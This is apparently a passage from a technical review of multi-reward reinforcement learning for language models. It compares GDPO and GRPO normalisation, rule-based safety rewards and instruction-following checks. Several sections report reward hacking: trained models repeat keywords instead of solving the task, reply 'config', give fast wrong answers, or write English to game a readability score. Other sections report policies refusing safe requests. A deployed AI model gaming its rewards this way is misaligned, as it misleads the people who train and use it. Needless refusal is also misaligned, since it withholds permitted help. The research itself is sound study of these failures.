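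GDPO still uses a weighted sum, but it recalculates the weights for every group. With equal nominal weights, it is equivalent to a constraint weight of $\lambda = s_r/s_c$. In the first JSON group, $\lambda$ is 2.45 and the advantages before the batch step are +1.00 for A, −0.18 for each B and −0.63 for C, so only A, the response that the user wanted, has a positive advantage. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) criticizes GDPO for this reason as an implicit form of reward weighting, in which conflicting rewards still interfere with each other.

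### The tool-calling test

Tool calling resembles the JSON case because the model has to write a request that other software can execute. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, on 4,000 examples with two rewards. The format reward was 1 if all the required fields appeared in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, based on how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values matched a reference answer. The model generated four responses to each prompt, training lasted 100 steps, and the team repeated every method five times. They tested the trained models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public benchmark for tool use.

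| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

On the 3-billion-parameter version, accuracy was 39.2% with GRPO and 40.9% with GDPO. The rate of correct format rose much less, from 81.6% to 82.2%.

The 0% is surprising because dropping the standard deviation removes the same denominator from both rewards, which leaves their balance within a group unchanged. It does change the balance between groups. If one response in four has valid format and all four are equally correct, the well-formatted response gets an advantage of +1.73 with the division and +0.75 without it. A group whose correctness scores range from −3 to 3 can still produce advantages near ±3 without the division, so prompts on which only the format varies have little influence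 on training. This may be why the model learned the tool calls but never the format, although Liu and colleagues mention only instability.

In the tool-calling test, the comparison between GRPO and GDPO mixes two effects. The correctness reward spans six points and the format reward spans one, and the GRPO baseline added them without reweighting. GDPO gave format a larger effective weight and also produced finer-grained advantages. The test did not include a GRPO run with a larger format weight, which would have separated the two effects.

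### The length study

In their experiments on mathematics, Liu and colleagues do vary the weights. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, an open reasoning model, for 500 steps on competition problems, generating 16 responses to each. One reward was 1 for a correct answer, and the other was 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Before training, the model solved 55.4% of the problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and 85.6% of its responses exceeded the limit.

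The length limit was much easier to learn than the mathematics. In a parallel run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both methods earned nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered under both methods, but more under GDPO. Under GRPO, it began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses in each batch grew longer.

A developer who cares more about correct answers would naturally lower the weight on length. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this had very little effect until the weight reached 0.25. At weights of 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME responses over the length limit was 2.1%, 2.5% and 2.3% under GRPO, and 0.2%, 1.5% and 0.8% under GDPO. At 0.25, it rose to 4.9% under GRPO and 3.9% under GDPO.

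Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty. The formula for effective weights suggests another reason under GRPO. When all the responses to a problem are right, or all are wrong, only the length reward varies within the group. Its weight then appears in both the numerator and the standard deviation and cancels, so a weight of 0.25 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1. This can't be the whole explanation, because the weight doesn't cancel under GDPO and violations hardly changed there either.

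Changing the reward itself had a much larger effect. The team paid the length reward only for correct responses, which is the direction of conditioning that protects quality. With a length weight of 1.0, the four combinations gave these results on AIME:

| | Accuracy | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
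| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Both plain versions left the model less accurate than before training, and only GDPO with the conditioned reward improved accuracy. That combination also produced more long responses, mainly on hard problems. Under its reward rule, a wrong answer gets no credit for being short, so training does not encourage the model to stop early on a problem it has not solved. On MATH, an easier benchmark, only 1.4% of the same model's responses were over the limit.

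Changing the weight also had more effect once the reward was conditioned. Under GRPO, violations on AIME rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the weight fell from 1.0 to 0.25. Under GDPO, they jumped from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first reduction and then stayed almost flat, so the weight did not control violations smoothly even with GDPO.

These sweeps allow a fairer comparison than a single pair of runs. Averaged over five benchmarks, conditioned GRPO with a weight of 0.75 had 70.0% accuracy and 14.6% violations, while conditioned GDPO with a weight of 0.25 had 71.2% and 13.8%. With a well-chosen weight for GRPO, GDPO's accuracy advantage is therefore about one point, much less than the 4.4 points on AIME in the table. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and the tables don't include any measure of variation between runs.

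The last experiment trained the same model to write code. With rewards for passed tests and for length, GDPO raised the pass rate on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, from 63.2% to 65.8% and left the share of long responses almost the same. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rate was 65.6% under both methods, but GDPO reduced long responses from 19.3% to 15.8% and faulty programs from 3.9% to 2.5%.

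### Replications and variants

In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO and GDPO on three tasks and reported the variation between runs. The tool-calling rows use only the single-turn part of a later version of the same benchmark. The text-to-SQL task, translating a question into a database query, had separate rewards for format, for a query that runs, and for the right result. In the instruction-following task, each prompt had five to thirteen constraints that a program could check, each with its own reward.

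| Accuracy (%), with standard deviation over runs | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B model, non-live | 78.0 ± 0.8 | 79.3 ± 1.7 |
| Tool calling, 1.5B model, live | 64.8 ± 0.6 | 67.1 ± 2.4 |
| Tool calling, 3B model, non-live | 81.8 ± 0.8 | 82.4 ± 0.5 |
| Tool calling, 3B model, live | 69.3 ± 0.1 | 68.9 ± 0.4 |
| Text-to-SQL, 3B model | 65.4 ± 1.2 | 67.3 ± 1.7 |
| Text-to-SQL, 7B model | 70.9 ± 0.3 | 71.6 ± 0.3 |
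| Instruction following, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5 ± 0.6 | 56.7 ± 0.8 |
| Instruction following, Qwen3-4B | 61.1 ± 0.3 | 61.4 ± 0.8 |

GDPO has the higher average in seven of the eight rows, but in five rows the difference is smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations. Its clearest benefit was faster learning, measured in training steps. On the 1.5B model, the format reward in tool calling reached 0.8 after a median of 19 steps with GDPO and 34 with GRPO.

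Zhai and colleagues argue that both methods waste much of the signal because they apply one advantage to every token of a response. If a model writes a perfect JSON object but adds a chatty introduction, the format penalty makes both less probable. Their method runs the model over its own response twice for each reward, once with the information that the checker uses and once without it. Tokens where the model's predictions change most get more of that reward's advantage. This brought the format reward to 0.8 in 13 steps and added 2.4 and 3.2 points over GDPO on IFBench, a test of constraints not seen in training. When the team shuffled the token weights within each text-to-SQL response, the gain over GDPO disappeared, which supports their explanation. Each training step took 10–20% longer. The method requires a check that can be written as text, so it cannot assign a length reward to particular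 tokens.

Many other variants keep GDPO's separate normalisation and adjust the weights during training. Zhai and colleagues tested one of them, SAW, on top of GDPO. Average text-to-SQL accuracy fell from 67.3% to 65.9% on the 3B model and rose from 71.6% to 72.2% on the 7B model. *CorrGRPO* (2026) changes the last step of GDPO to account for correlations between rewards. When combined with GDPO, it only rescales the update, and the paper claims compatibility with GDPO but no general improvement over it.

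Separate normalisation also helped with rewards unrelated to format. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models that generate many tokens in parallel, using one reward for accuracy and another for speed. Without separate normalisation, training was noisier and slower and reached a lower peak. But when every response to a prompt was wrong, only the speed reward varied, so the model learned to produce wrong answers quickly. The researchers therefore dropped prompts for which the model gave no correct response.

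In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) used one reward for answers that agreed with the model's other answers and another for text in which the model was confident, with no outside checker. When they summed the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward dominated the gradient by about a factor of ten, and accuracy fell. Normalising the rewards separately corrected the imbalance but didn't prevent over-optimisation of both. The model still degenerated after about 240 steps, and they had to add another penalty to stop this.

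The negative evidence comes from *What Broke & Why*, whose training logs cover four attempts to normalise several rewards separately. None beat a baseline that gated the side rewards on correctness. The first attempt used plain GDPO with five rewards, and *What Broke & Why* concludes that the side rewards diluted correctness. The theory of Ichihara and colleagues predicts some dilution, because each of $K$ unrelated rewards has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, or 0.45 for five rewards. The logs are weak evidence, though. One run became unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory, so not every failure was a fault of the method.

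### A single violation among sixteen responses

Standardising a nearly constant reward magnifies the few differences that remain. If 15 of 16 responses comply, the mean compliance score is 0.94 and its standard deviation is 0.24. Each compliant response gets a constraint advantage of +0.26, and the noncompliant one gets −3.87. In a group of 64 with one noncompliant response, that response would get −7.9. GDPO's batch step rescales these advantages but does not remove the imbalance within the group. The violation would lower the advantage by only about 0.9 in a plain sum with weights of 1 and an unrelated preference score with a spread of 1.

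This may be what the developer wants with a strict JSON parser, because it keeps the penalty strong for the last few violations. It is riskier with a judge model. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of compliant responses, about 15% of fully compliant groups of 16 would contain at least one false rejection, and a compliant response that was the only one rejected in its group would get −3.87 for its format.

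*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO in general. After division by the standard deviation, the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards, so halving the standard deviation quadruples it. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), by contrast, argues that the division acts as an adaptive step size, with larger steps where rewards vary little. Whether larger steps help depends on whether the small remaining differences in reward are real or noise.

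### Normalising a noisy preference score

The GDPO experiments score every reward with rules, which check field order, matches with reference tool calls, length, answer correctness, whether code passes tests and whether it runs. They don't use a preference reward model, whose scores are noisier.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, analyse how normalisation affects such a score by modelling the measured reward as true quality plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Noise then makes up 20% of the variance in scores on a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of 1, but 96% where that standard deviation is only 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores gives both prompts updates of the same size. Without the division, the second prompt's updates would be less than half as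 large as the first's.

When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 10,000 user prompts with a preference reward model as the only reward, removing the standard deviation raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares responses, from 48.7% to 52.6%. Its win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, another benchmark, rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. The change made little difference with yes-or-no rewards for mathematics.

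In the tool-calling test, the same change reduced correct format to 0%. The two results are compatible because one experiment had a single noisy reward and the other had two exact rewards with very different ranges. A developer who combines a preference score with a format check has to deal with both noise and mismatched ranges. One option, which neither team tried, would be to standardise compliance within each group and divide preference scores by one fixed number for all prompts. This would match their scales without magnifying small differences between preference scores.

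Another way to handle unreliable scores is to keep only their order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GOPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces the scores in a group with ranks, on the grounds that a reward model trained on comparisons learns only which response is better. Ranking limits the influence of an extreme score, but it treats a difference of 0.01 the same as a difference of 3, so it can magnify noise between near-equal responses, as normalisation does.

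Separate normalisation can still work with learned scores. Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one learned score for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, a Llama model learned to maximise readability by writing simple English instead of Japanese. GPT-4o-mini, as a judge, preferred its output to that of the untrained model only 35.6% of the time, compared with 42.6% after training without dividing by the standard deviation and 68.8% after separate normalisation. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports better image captions from GDPO than from GRPO, with model-judged rewards for correctness, coverage and style. In these cases, one reward dominating apparently did more harm than magnified noise. However, neither setting has a general preference score that favours breaking a format rule.

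### When preference favours the violation

That conflict creates a problem that could not appear in the tool-calling test, where the rewards did not conflict. Once training has made the empty object rare, a group may contain only complete JSON (A) and wrapped JSON (B). A always has the higher compliance score and B the higher preference score. After separate normalisation the two rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel. Every response then gets an advantage of zero, regardless of how many of each there are or how large the preference gap is. A plain weighted sum with a compliance weight of 5 would favour A in the same group.

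The cancellation would be partial in real groups because their responses vary more. A developer can avoid it by giving compliance the larger nominal weight. This also protects against some extreme preference scores. If only one response in a group violates the constraint, no preference score can give it a positive advantage before the batch step. But in a group of only A and B, the size of the preference gap then has no effect. Training would favour the bare JSON just as strongly whether users valued the explanation around it a great deal or hardly at all.

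## Experiments that add rule checks to a learned preference model

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a family of reasoning models, gives some idea of how much training on a general preference score can reduce a model's ability to follow instructions that a program can check. The team trained three models with GRPO on the score of a 72-billion-parameter preference reward model, with no KL penalty. Their Arena-Hard scores rose from between 70 and 77 to about 90 or higher. But on IFEval, a public test of such instructions, the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction fell from 66.3% to 45.5% for one 8-billion-parameter model, from 70.8% to 50.1% for another, and from 69.8% to 56.2% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

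The team attributes the drop to overlap between the training and test prompts, and to a preference model that encourages qualities that conflict with strict constraints. Scores rose slightly on IFBench, a harder test of the same kind, so the drop was not general.

The NVIDIA team did build one rule into this stage. If a response to an English prompt contained words from another language, it received the lowest score in the batch minus 10. This rule is a hard filter, and because its penalty score is set relative to the preference scores, their arbitrary zero point doesn't matter.

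### Rules about refusals

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, is the fullest published account of adding many checks to a preference model. The researchers wanted a chatbot to refuse unsafe requests in a prescribed style and to answer safe ones. They began with a helpful-only preference model, trained on comparisons that included no unsafe requests. A hard refusal, such as to a request for malware, should contain only a short apology and a statement that the model cannot help. A soft refusal, for a user who mentions self-harm, should acknowledge the user's feelings and gently suggest seeking help. The chatbot should answer safe requests even when they contain alarming words.

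The team broke this policy into propositions, true-or-false statements about a response such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model, the grader, judges one proposition at a time, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes a numerical feature. Mu and colleagues found that models judge such narrow questions more accurately than they rate a response against a whole policy. Five more features give the probability that the response belongs to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. Hard refusals have 20 features in all, soft refusals 23 and answers to safe requests 18. The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's prompts.

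The total reward adds the features $\phi_i$, each times its own weight, to the preference score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

This is a weighted sum with about twenty constraint scores instead of one. The team trained the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which is older than GRPO and does not rescale rewards within each group of responses.

### Fitting the weights to ranked examples

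Mu and colleagues did not choose the weights by trial and error. For each safety prompt they had a model write four responses of known quality. If the prompt called for a hard refusal, the four were one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and one response with the disallowed content. The written policy determines how these rank, so nobody has to compare them by hand. The team then looked for the weights that minimise a hinge loss, averaged over every pair in which response $a$ should rank above response $b$:

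$$\max\big(0,\ 1 + R(x,y_b) - R(x,y_a)\big)$$

The loss is zero when the better response scores at least one point higher than the other. Otherwise, it is proportional to the shortfall. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the arbitrary offset in the preference score cancels.

The JSON example shows how the fit works, again with invented numbers. Suppose the developer ranks the complete JSON (A) above the wrapped JSON (B), and B above the empty object (C). The only feature is 1 if a parser accepts the whole output and 0 otherwise. The preference scores for A, B and C are 1, 2 and −1.

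| Weight on valid format | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Loss for "A above B" | Loss for "B above C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A leads C by two points in every row, so that pair never adds to the loss. Only a weight of 2 satisfies the other two pairs. On a second prompt, where the preference model gives B a score of 3, only a weight of 3 would work, so no single weight fits both prompts. The developer can solve this by adding a completeness feature, which is 1 for A and B because they include every requested field, and 0 for C. A weight of 3 on valid format and 1 on completeness then ranks all three responses correctly on both prompts, with the required margin. Mu and colleagues similarly suggest adding features, or using a non-linear model, when the fitted reward still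 ranks responses wrongly.

Even when the reward ranks responses correctly, the compliance rate also depends on the KL penalty coefficient, $\beta$. In the original example, a format weight of 2 gives 45% compliance at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$. A developer who changes $\beta$ may therefore also have to change the one-point margin in the hinge loss.

Fitting the weights takes only a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few of them, and about 300 prompts per response type were enough for a low error rate. A developer who trains a new preference model can refit the weights to it.

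### Testing the reward before training

Mu and colleagues held back some of the ranked responses to test the reward before any reinforcement learning. On prompts that called for a hard refusal, the preference model alone did not separate ideal refusals, faulty refusals and disallowed responses. Adding the rule reward separated the three groups in the right order.

They also measured an error rate, the share of comparisons involving an ideal response in which the other response scored higher. This rate depended heavily on the grader. The largest grader was comparable in size to GPT-4, and the other three were trained with roughly 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.001% as much compute as the largest.

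| Grader | Accuracy on propositions | Ranking errors, hard refusals | Ranking errors, soft refusals | Ranking errors, safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The small grader was wrong on almost a third of the propositions, yet the reward built on it misranked under 1% of the hard-refusal comparisons. The results for single propositions suggest why. On whether a response states an inability to comply, the extra-small grader was right 5.6% of the time and the small one 94.4%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if one grader always answered "yes" and the other always "no". But the reward uses the grader's probabilities rather than its final answers. A grader that always answers "no" may still give "no" a lower probability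 when the statement is true, and a fitted weight can magnify that difference, which a fixed weight on yes-or-no answers could not do.

Training revealed a problem that this test had missed. With larger graders, the policy stayed about as safe and refused fewer safe requests, but the style of its hard refusals got worse before it improved. Style was worse with the intermediate graders than with the smallest, even though the intermediate graders made far fewer errors when ranking hard refusals. The team thinks that the smallest grader mostly rewarded refusing, so the policy learned to refuse well, while the intermediate graders taught it to refuse less often but could not judge style. A reward that ranks prepared examples almost perfectly can therefore still steer the policy badly on the responses it writes itself.

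### Results after training

The main comparison covers three large models. The first was trained with the helpful-only preference model, the second with a preference model that also learned from human safety comparisons, and the third with the helpful-only preference model plus the rule reward. Researchers on the team labelled the responses without seeing which model had written each one.

| Training signal | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
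|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only preference model | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety comparisons added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule reward added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates, so it drops sharply if either one is low. The standard errors are about one point, so the rule reward's 5.4-point lead over human safety data is well beyond them, but its 1.3-point lead over the helpful-only model is not.

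The helpful-only model benefits from the mix of prompts, since only 70 of the 353 called for a hard refusal. The team also tested the models on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and graded the responses automatically. The helpful-only model produced disallowed content in 31% of responses, the rule-trained model in 4% and the model trained on human safety data in 0.2%. F1 weights unsafe answers and needless refusals equally, so a developer who considers unsafe answers much worse might prefer the human data.

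This comparison changes both the source of the safety signal and how it enters training. Two experiments on medium-sized models better isolate the effect of the rule reward, because they add it to a preference model already trained on safety data. With recent human data, needless refusals fell from 24.7% to 8.3% of safe requests, while disallowed content rose from 0.7% to 3.8%. With outdated safety data, both failures became rarer. The rule reward thus corrected a preference model that was too cautious, whereas the helpful-only model had been too permissive.

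### Rules in the reward or in the comparisons

A developer could instead use the rules to label comparisons and train a single preference model on them. Mu and colleagues had trouble with this approach when preparing their human-data baseline. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the preference data, and only a third of the safe prompts in the comparisons included a refusal as a bad example. The resulting preference model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers, and the policy learned to refuse every safe prompt in the test. To get a usable baseline, the team had to replace some responses with refusals and train again.

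Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, used the same approach with more selective labelling. From a pool of 100 safety rules, they picked five for each pair of responses, favouring rules that were relevant to the prompt and on which the two responses differed most. A language model rated both responses on those rules, and the response with the higher average rating was labelled as preferred. An 8-billion-parameter preference model trained on these labels led the safety section of the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025.

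This method merges the rules with general preferences inside the preference model, so the developer has no separate weight to adjust during reinforcement learning. If the policy violates a rule too often, the developer has to change the comparisons and retrain the preference model. For requirements that a parser can check exactly, the method also replaces an exact result with a learned estimate.

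### Fitted and hand-set weights

In an appendix, Mu and colleagues compare the fitted weights with hand-set ones. The hand-set reward used only the five classes: 1 point for an ideal response, 1/3 for one with small faults of style, −1/3 for an unacceptable response or an illogical one, and −1 for disallowed content. In a second run, the team multiplied all the scores by 10. The table also includes runs that remove one part of the method. All the runs used medium-sized models and were scored automatically.

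| Training signal | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Supervised examples, then preference model only | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Preference model and fitted rule reward | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Preference model and hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Preference model and hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
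| Fitted rule reward without the preference score | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |

(The appendix prints the headings of the first two columns the other way round for these runs. That contradicts the paper's own text, which the table here follows.)

The three ways of setting weights are hard to distinguish on F1. The fitted reward scores 94.1 and the hand-set ones score 93.1 and 92.9, with standard errors of 0.8 to 0.9. They differ in style. With the smaller hand-set weights, an ideal refusal earns only two-thirds of a point more than one with stylistic faults, which was apparently too little to outweigh the preference model's higher scores for longer refusals. Multiplying these weights by 10 fixed most of the style problems but made the policy refuse 12% of safe requests. The fitted reward achieved better style with half as many needless refusals.

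Fitting the weights may not explain all of the improvement, because the fitted reward also used the individual propositions, with separate weights for each type of response. A hand-set reward with the same features would be a fairer comparison, but choosing about sixty weights by hand would be impractical.

One run removed the preference score from safety prompts, training the policy on the rule reward alone there and on the preference score for all other prompts. The policy refused slightly more safe requests, but the 2.4-point difference is within about one and a half standard errors, so the preference score contributed little on these prompts. However, the three measures in the table record only whether the policy answered a safe request, not the quality of the answer, where a preference score should matter most.

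Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AutoRule*, also scaled a rule reward by hand. They asked a reasoning model why one response in a pair was better, extracted rules from its reasoning, and had a small judge model check every response against them. The rule reward was ten times the share of rules satisfied, minus 7.5, and they added it to a preference score. They chose these numbers to match the range of the preference model's scores, but the −7.5 cancels under GRPO, so only the factor of 10 affects training.

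GRPO with the preference model alone reached a length-controlled win rate of 15.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, and adding the rule checks raised it to 21.6%. The judge counted a rule as satisfied only if the response was also concise, so some of the gain may come from brevity, although a plain length penalty reached only 16.2%. The rules came from preference data and mostly describe good conversation, so they seldom conflict with the preference score. The experiment therefore supports adding explicit checks to a noisy preference model, but it does not test requirements that conflict with the preference score.

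### From refusal style to JSON

An ideal hard refusal, like an ideal JSON-only response, contains the required element and nothing else. In both cases, a preference model tends to score responses with extra text higher. Mu and colleagues suggest extending their method to other style requirements, such as a rule against slang in an essay, with the preference model scoring qualities like coherence, but they leave this to future work.

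The second row of the table is the most relevant to format. After supervised training on ideal examples, the policy wrote 56.2% of its hard refusals in the ideal style. After reinforcement learning on the helpful-only preference score, it wrote none that way. Training on preference alone can evidently remove a format learned from examples completely. When the rule reward was added, the share in the ideal style rose to 76.7%. Even without the supervised examples, the rule reward brought it to 61.7%.

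Grading should be easier for JSON, since a parser can check whether the whole output is valid and whether each required field is present. The developer would need a language-model grader only to judge content, such as whether the values are plausible. The fitted weights could then balance valid syntax against completeness, as in the worked example.

Other parts of the method carry over less well to JSON output. All ideal hard refusals look much alike, so the rules can describe them almost completely. Good JSON differs from prompt to prompt, and checking its form reveals little about whether the information is right. Training would therefore have to rely on the preference score much more than it did in the refusal experiments.

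The method also requires identifying which rules apply to each prompt. Automatic labels for the three response types agreed with human labels on 85% to 96% of prompts. With a similar error rate for format, the method would penalise some explanations that users had asked for. This problem does not arise if customers request JSON through a software setting.

Finally, the reward is still a sum, and the fit gives no guarantee against compensation in responses unlike the prepared examples.

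### A quality bonus that depends on the check

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, combined a preference model with programs that check output constraints, including constraints on format. They wrote 29 new kinds of constraint for training and another 58 that make up IFBench. The training prompts contain several constraints, and the check reward $V$ is the sum of the points for the constraints the response meets.

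When trained on the checks alone, the policy sometimes met the constraints but neglected the task. One prompt contained a word problem about the price of flowers and required certain keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The trained model kept repeating the highlighted keywords and never attempted the problem.

To discourage this, they added the score $S$ of a preference reward model, but only for responses that met at least one constraint:

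$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly this preference model's average score over a large set of responses. For a single constraint worth one point, a compliant response gets 2 if it scores above the threshold and 0.5 if not, and a violation gets 0. This is a conditioned reward that protects the constraint. In the JSON example, with the threshold at 0, the complete JSON gets 2, the empty object 0.5 and the wrapped JSON 0. In a GRPO group with one complete object, two wrapped ones and one empty one, the advantages are +1.68 for the complete object, −0.76 for each wrapped one and −0.15 for the empty one, so the update encourages only the complete object, which is what the user wanted.

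The protection is weaker when a prompt has several constraints. Suppose there are five, worth one point each. A response that meets all five but scores below the threshold gets 4.5, while one that meets four and scores above it gets 5. The condition is met if the response satisfies any constraint, so a high preference score can again make up for a violation. Requiring all five would prevent this but make the reward signal sparser.

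The threshold limits over-optimisation because the policy gets no extra reward for pushing the preference score far beyond 7. But if every compliant response to a prompt scores on the same side of 7, the thresholded score cannot distinguish between them.

Pyatkin and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and obtained these results:

| | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
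|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checks and preference bonus | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on checks alone lowered the score on AlpacaEval 2, the measure of general quality, by about 12 points. With the bonus, the score fell by only 2 points, but the gain on IFEval was roughly half as large and the gain on IFBench was roughly a quarter as large.

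The run with the bonus lasted 1,100 steps with 8 samples per prompt, while the standard recipe used 16 samples and around 2,000 steps, so this is not a strict comparison of the two rules. A policy trained for less time stays closer to its starting point on every measure, which is also the pattern in the table. Separating the effect of the bonus from that of shorter training would require a run on checks alone with the same number of steps and samples per prompt.

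### Several bonuses on the same data

It is hard to find published experiments that compare two ways of combining rule checks with a preference reward model on the same data. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), for example, trains on program checks alone and notes that open-ended tasks would probably need a learned reward model, which could introduce bias.

The closest match uses a judge model in place of a preference reward model. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained on 95,373 prompts released by Pyatkin and colleagues. The check reward is the share of constraints that a response meets. Yoon, Seo and colleagues first confirmed that training on checks alone lowers response quality. Across five model configurations of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, compliance on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's quality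 rating, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. One prompt asked for an explanation of a piece of code, with no word used more than five times in the explanation. The trained model replied "config", which is equivalent to an empty JSON object.

A stronger KL penalty did not solve the problem. On the smallest model, the team had to raise $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.05 to restore the original quality. At that setting, compliance was 23.0%, up from 22.2% before training.

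The team then tried three bonuses on top of the check reward, each given only if the response met at least one constraint. The first, which follows the idea of Pyatkin and colleagues, adds 0.1 if a judge model rates the response above the judge's average.

The other two need no judge. Yoon and colleagues note that, by Bayes' rule, the ideal response $y$ to a request $x$ with a constraint $c$ maximises

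$$\log p(c\mid x,y) + \log p(y\mid x)$$

The checks replace the first term. The second term is the probability of the response given the request alone, which the starting model can estimate. For example, "config" would be an unlikely reply to someone who had asked only for an explanation. The direct version of this bonus increases with the average probability per token, up to a maximum of 0.1.

The direct bonus failed. The smallest model learned to write long, repetitive text, because repetition is easy to predict. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, below the 2.16 from training on checks alone. The bonus was a poor measure of quality, and it had this effect even though it could never exceed a tenth of the check reward's maximum. The normalisation in GRPO may explain why, since the size of the bonus cancels in any group where only the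 bonus varies.

Yoon and colleagues therefore gave the bonus of 0.1 only to responses whose probability falls within a set range. Before training, they sampled one response to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone, and measured how probable each was as a reply to the request alone. These two probabilities are the limits of the range. A response below the range keeps only its check reward, and one above it gets a total reward of zero, even if it meets every constraint.

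Over the five configurations, the band raised compliance to 34.6% and kept quality at 4.59. The checks alone raised compliance more than twice as much but lowered quality. With the band, quality stayed at the original level for every bonus size from 0.001 to 1, as expected from the argument about normalisation.

The team compared the band with the judge bonus on two of the models:

| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B, compliance | Tülu 3 8B, quality | Qwen3-4B, compliance | Qwen3-4B, quality |
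|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model as judge | 28.1% | 4.64 | 39.3% | 5.23 |
| Larger model as judge | 26.9% | 5.43 | 41.0% | 5.32 |
| Probability band | 29.8% | 5.23 | 43.3% | 4.95 |

The larger judge gave the highest quality on both models, and the band gave the highest compliance. The training judges used the same rating instructions as GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluation, which favours them on quality. For the Tülu model, quality depended more on which judge was used than on whether a judge or the band was used. A preference reward model could behave differently from the judges and the band, since its score might favour a response that breaks a rule.

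Yoon and colleagues also tested the models on ComplexBench, which has more varied instructions, and scored format and usefulness separately. Training on the checks alone beat the band on output format and length in four of the five configurations, but it left all five models worse on usefulness and factual accuracy than they were before training.

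## Experiments with rewards for abstaining

Any reward for abstaining implicitly sets a confidence level above which the model earns more reward on average by answering. Adding a preference reward model changes that level.

### The confidence at which answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns $R_c$, a wrong one $R_w$ and an abstention $R_a$. A model that is right with probability $p$ expects $pR_c+(1-p)R_w$ from answering. This is more than $R_a$ when

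$$p > \frac{R_a-R_w}{R_c-R_w}$$

With rewards of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining, the break-even confidence is 50%. If the reward for a wrong answer is −3 instead, the break-even confidence rises to 75%.

Now add a preference reward model with weight $w$, and suppose it scores any attempted answer $D$ points above an abstention on the same question. Answering then pays when $2p-1+wD>0$, or

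$$p > \frac{1-wD}{2}$$

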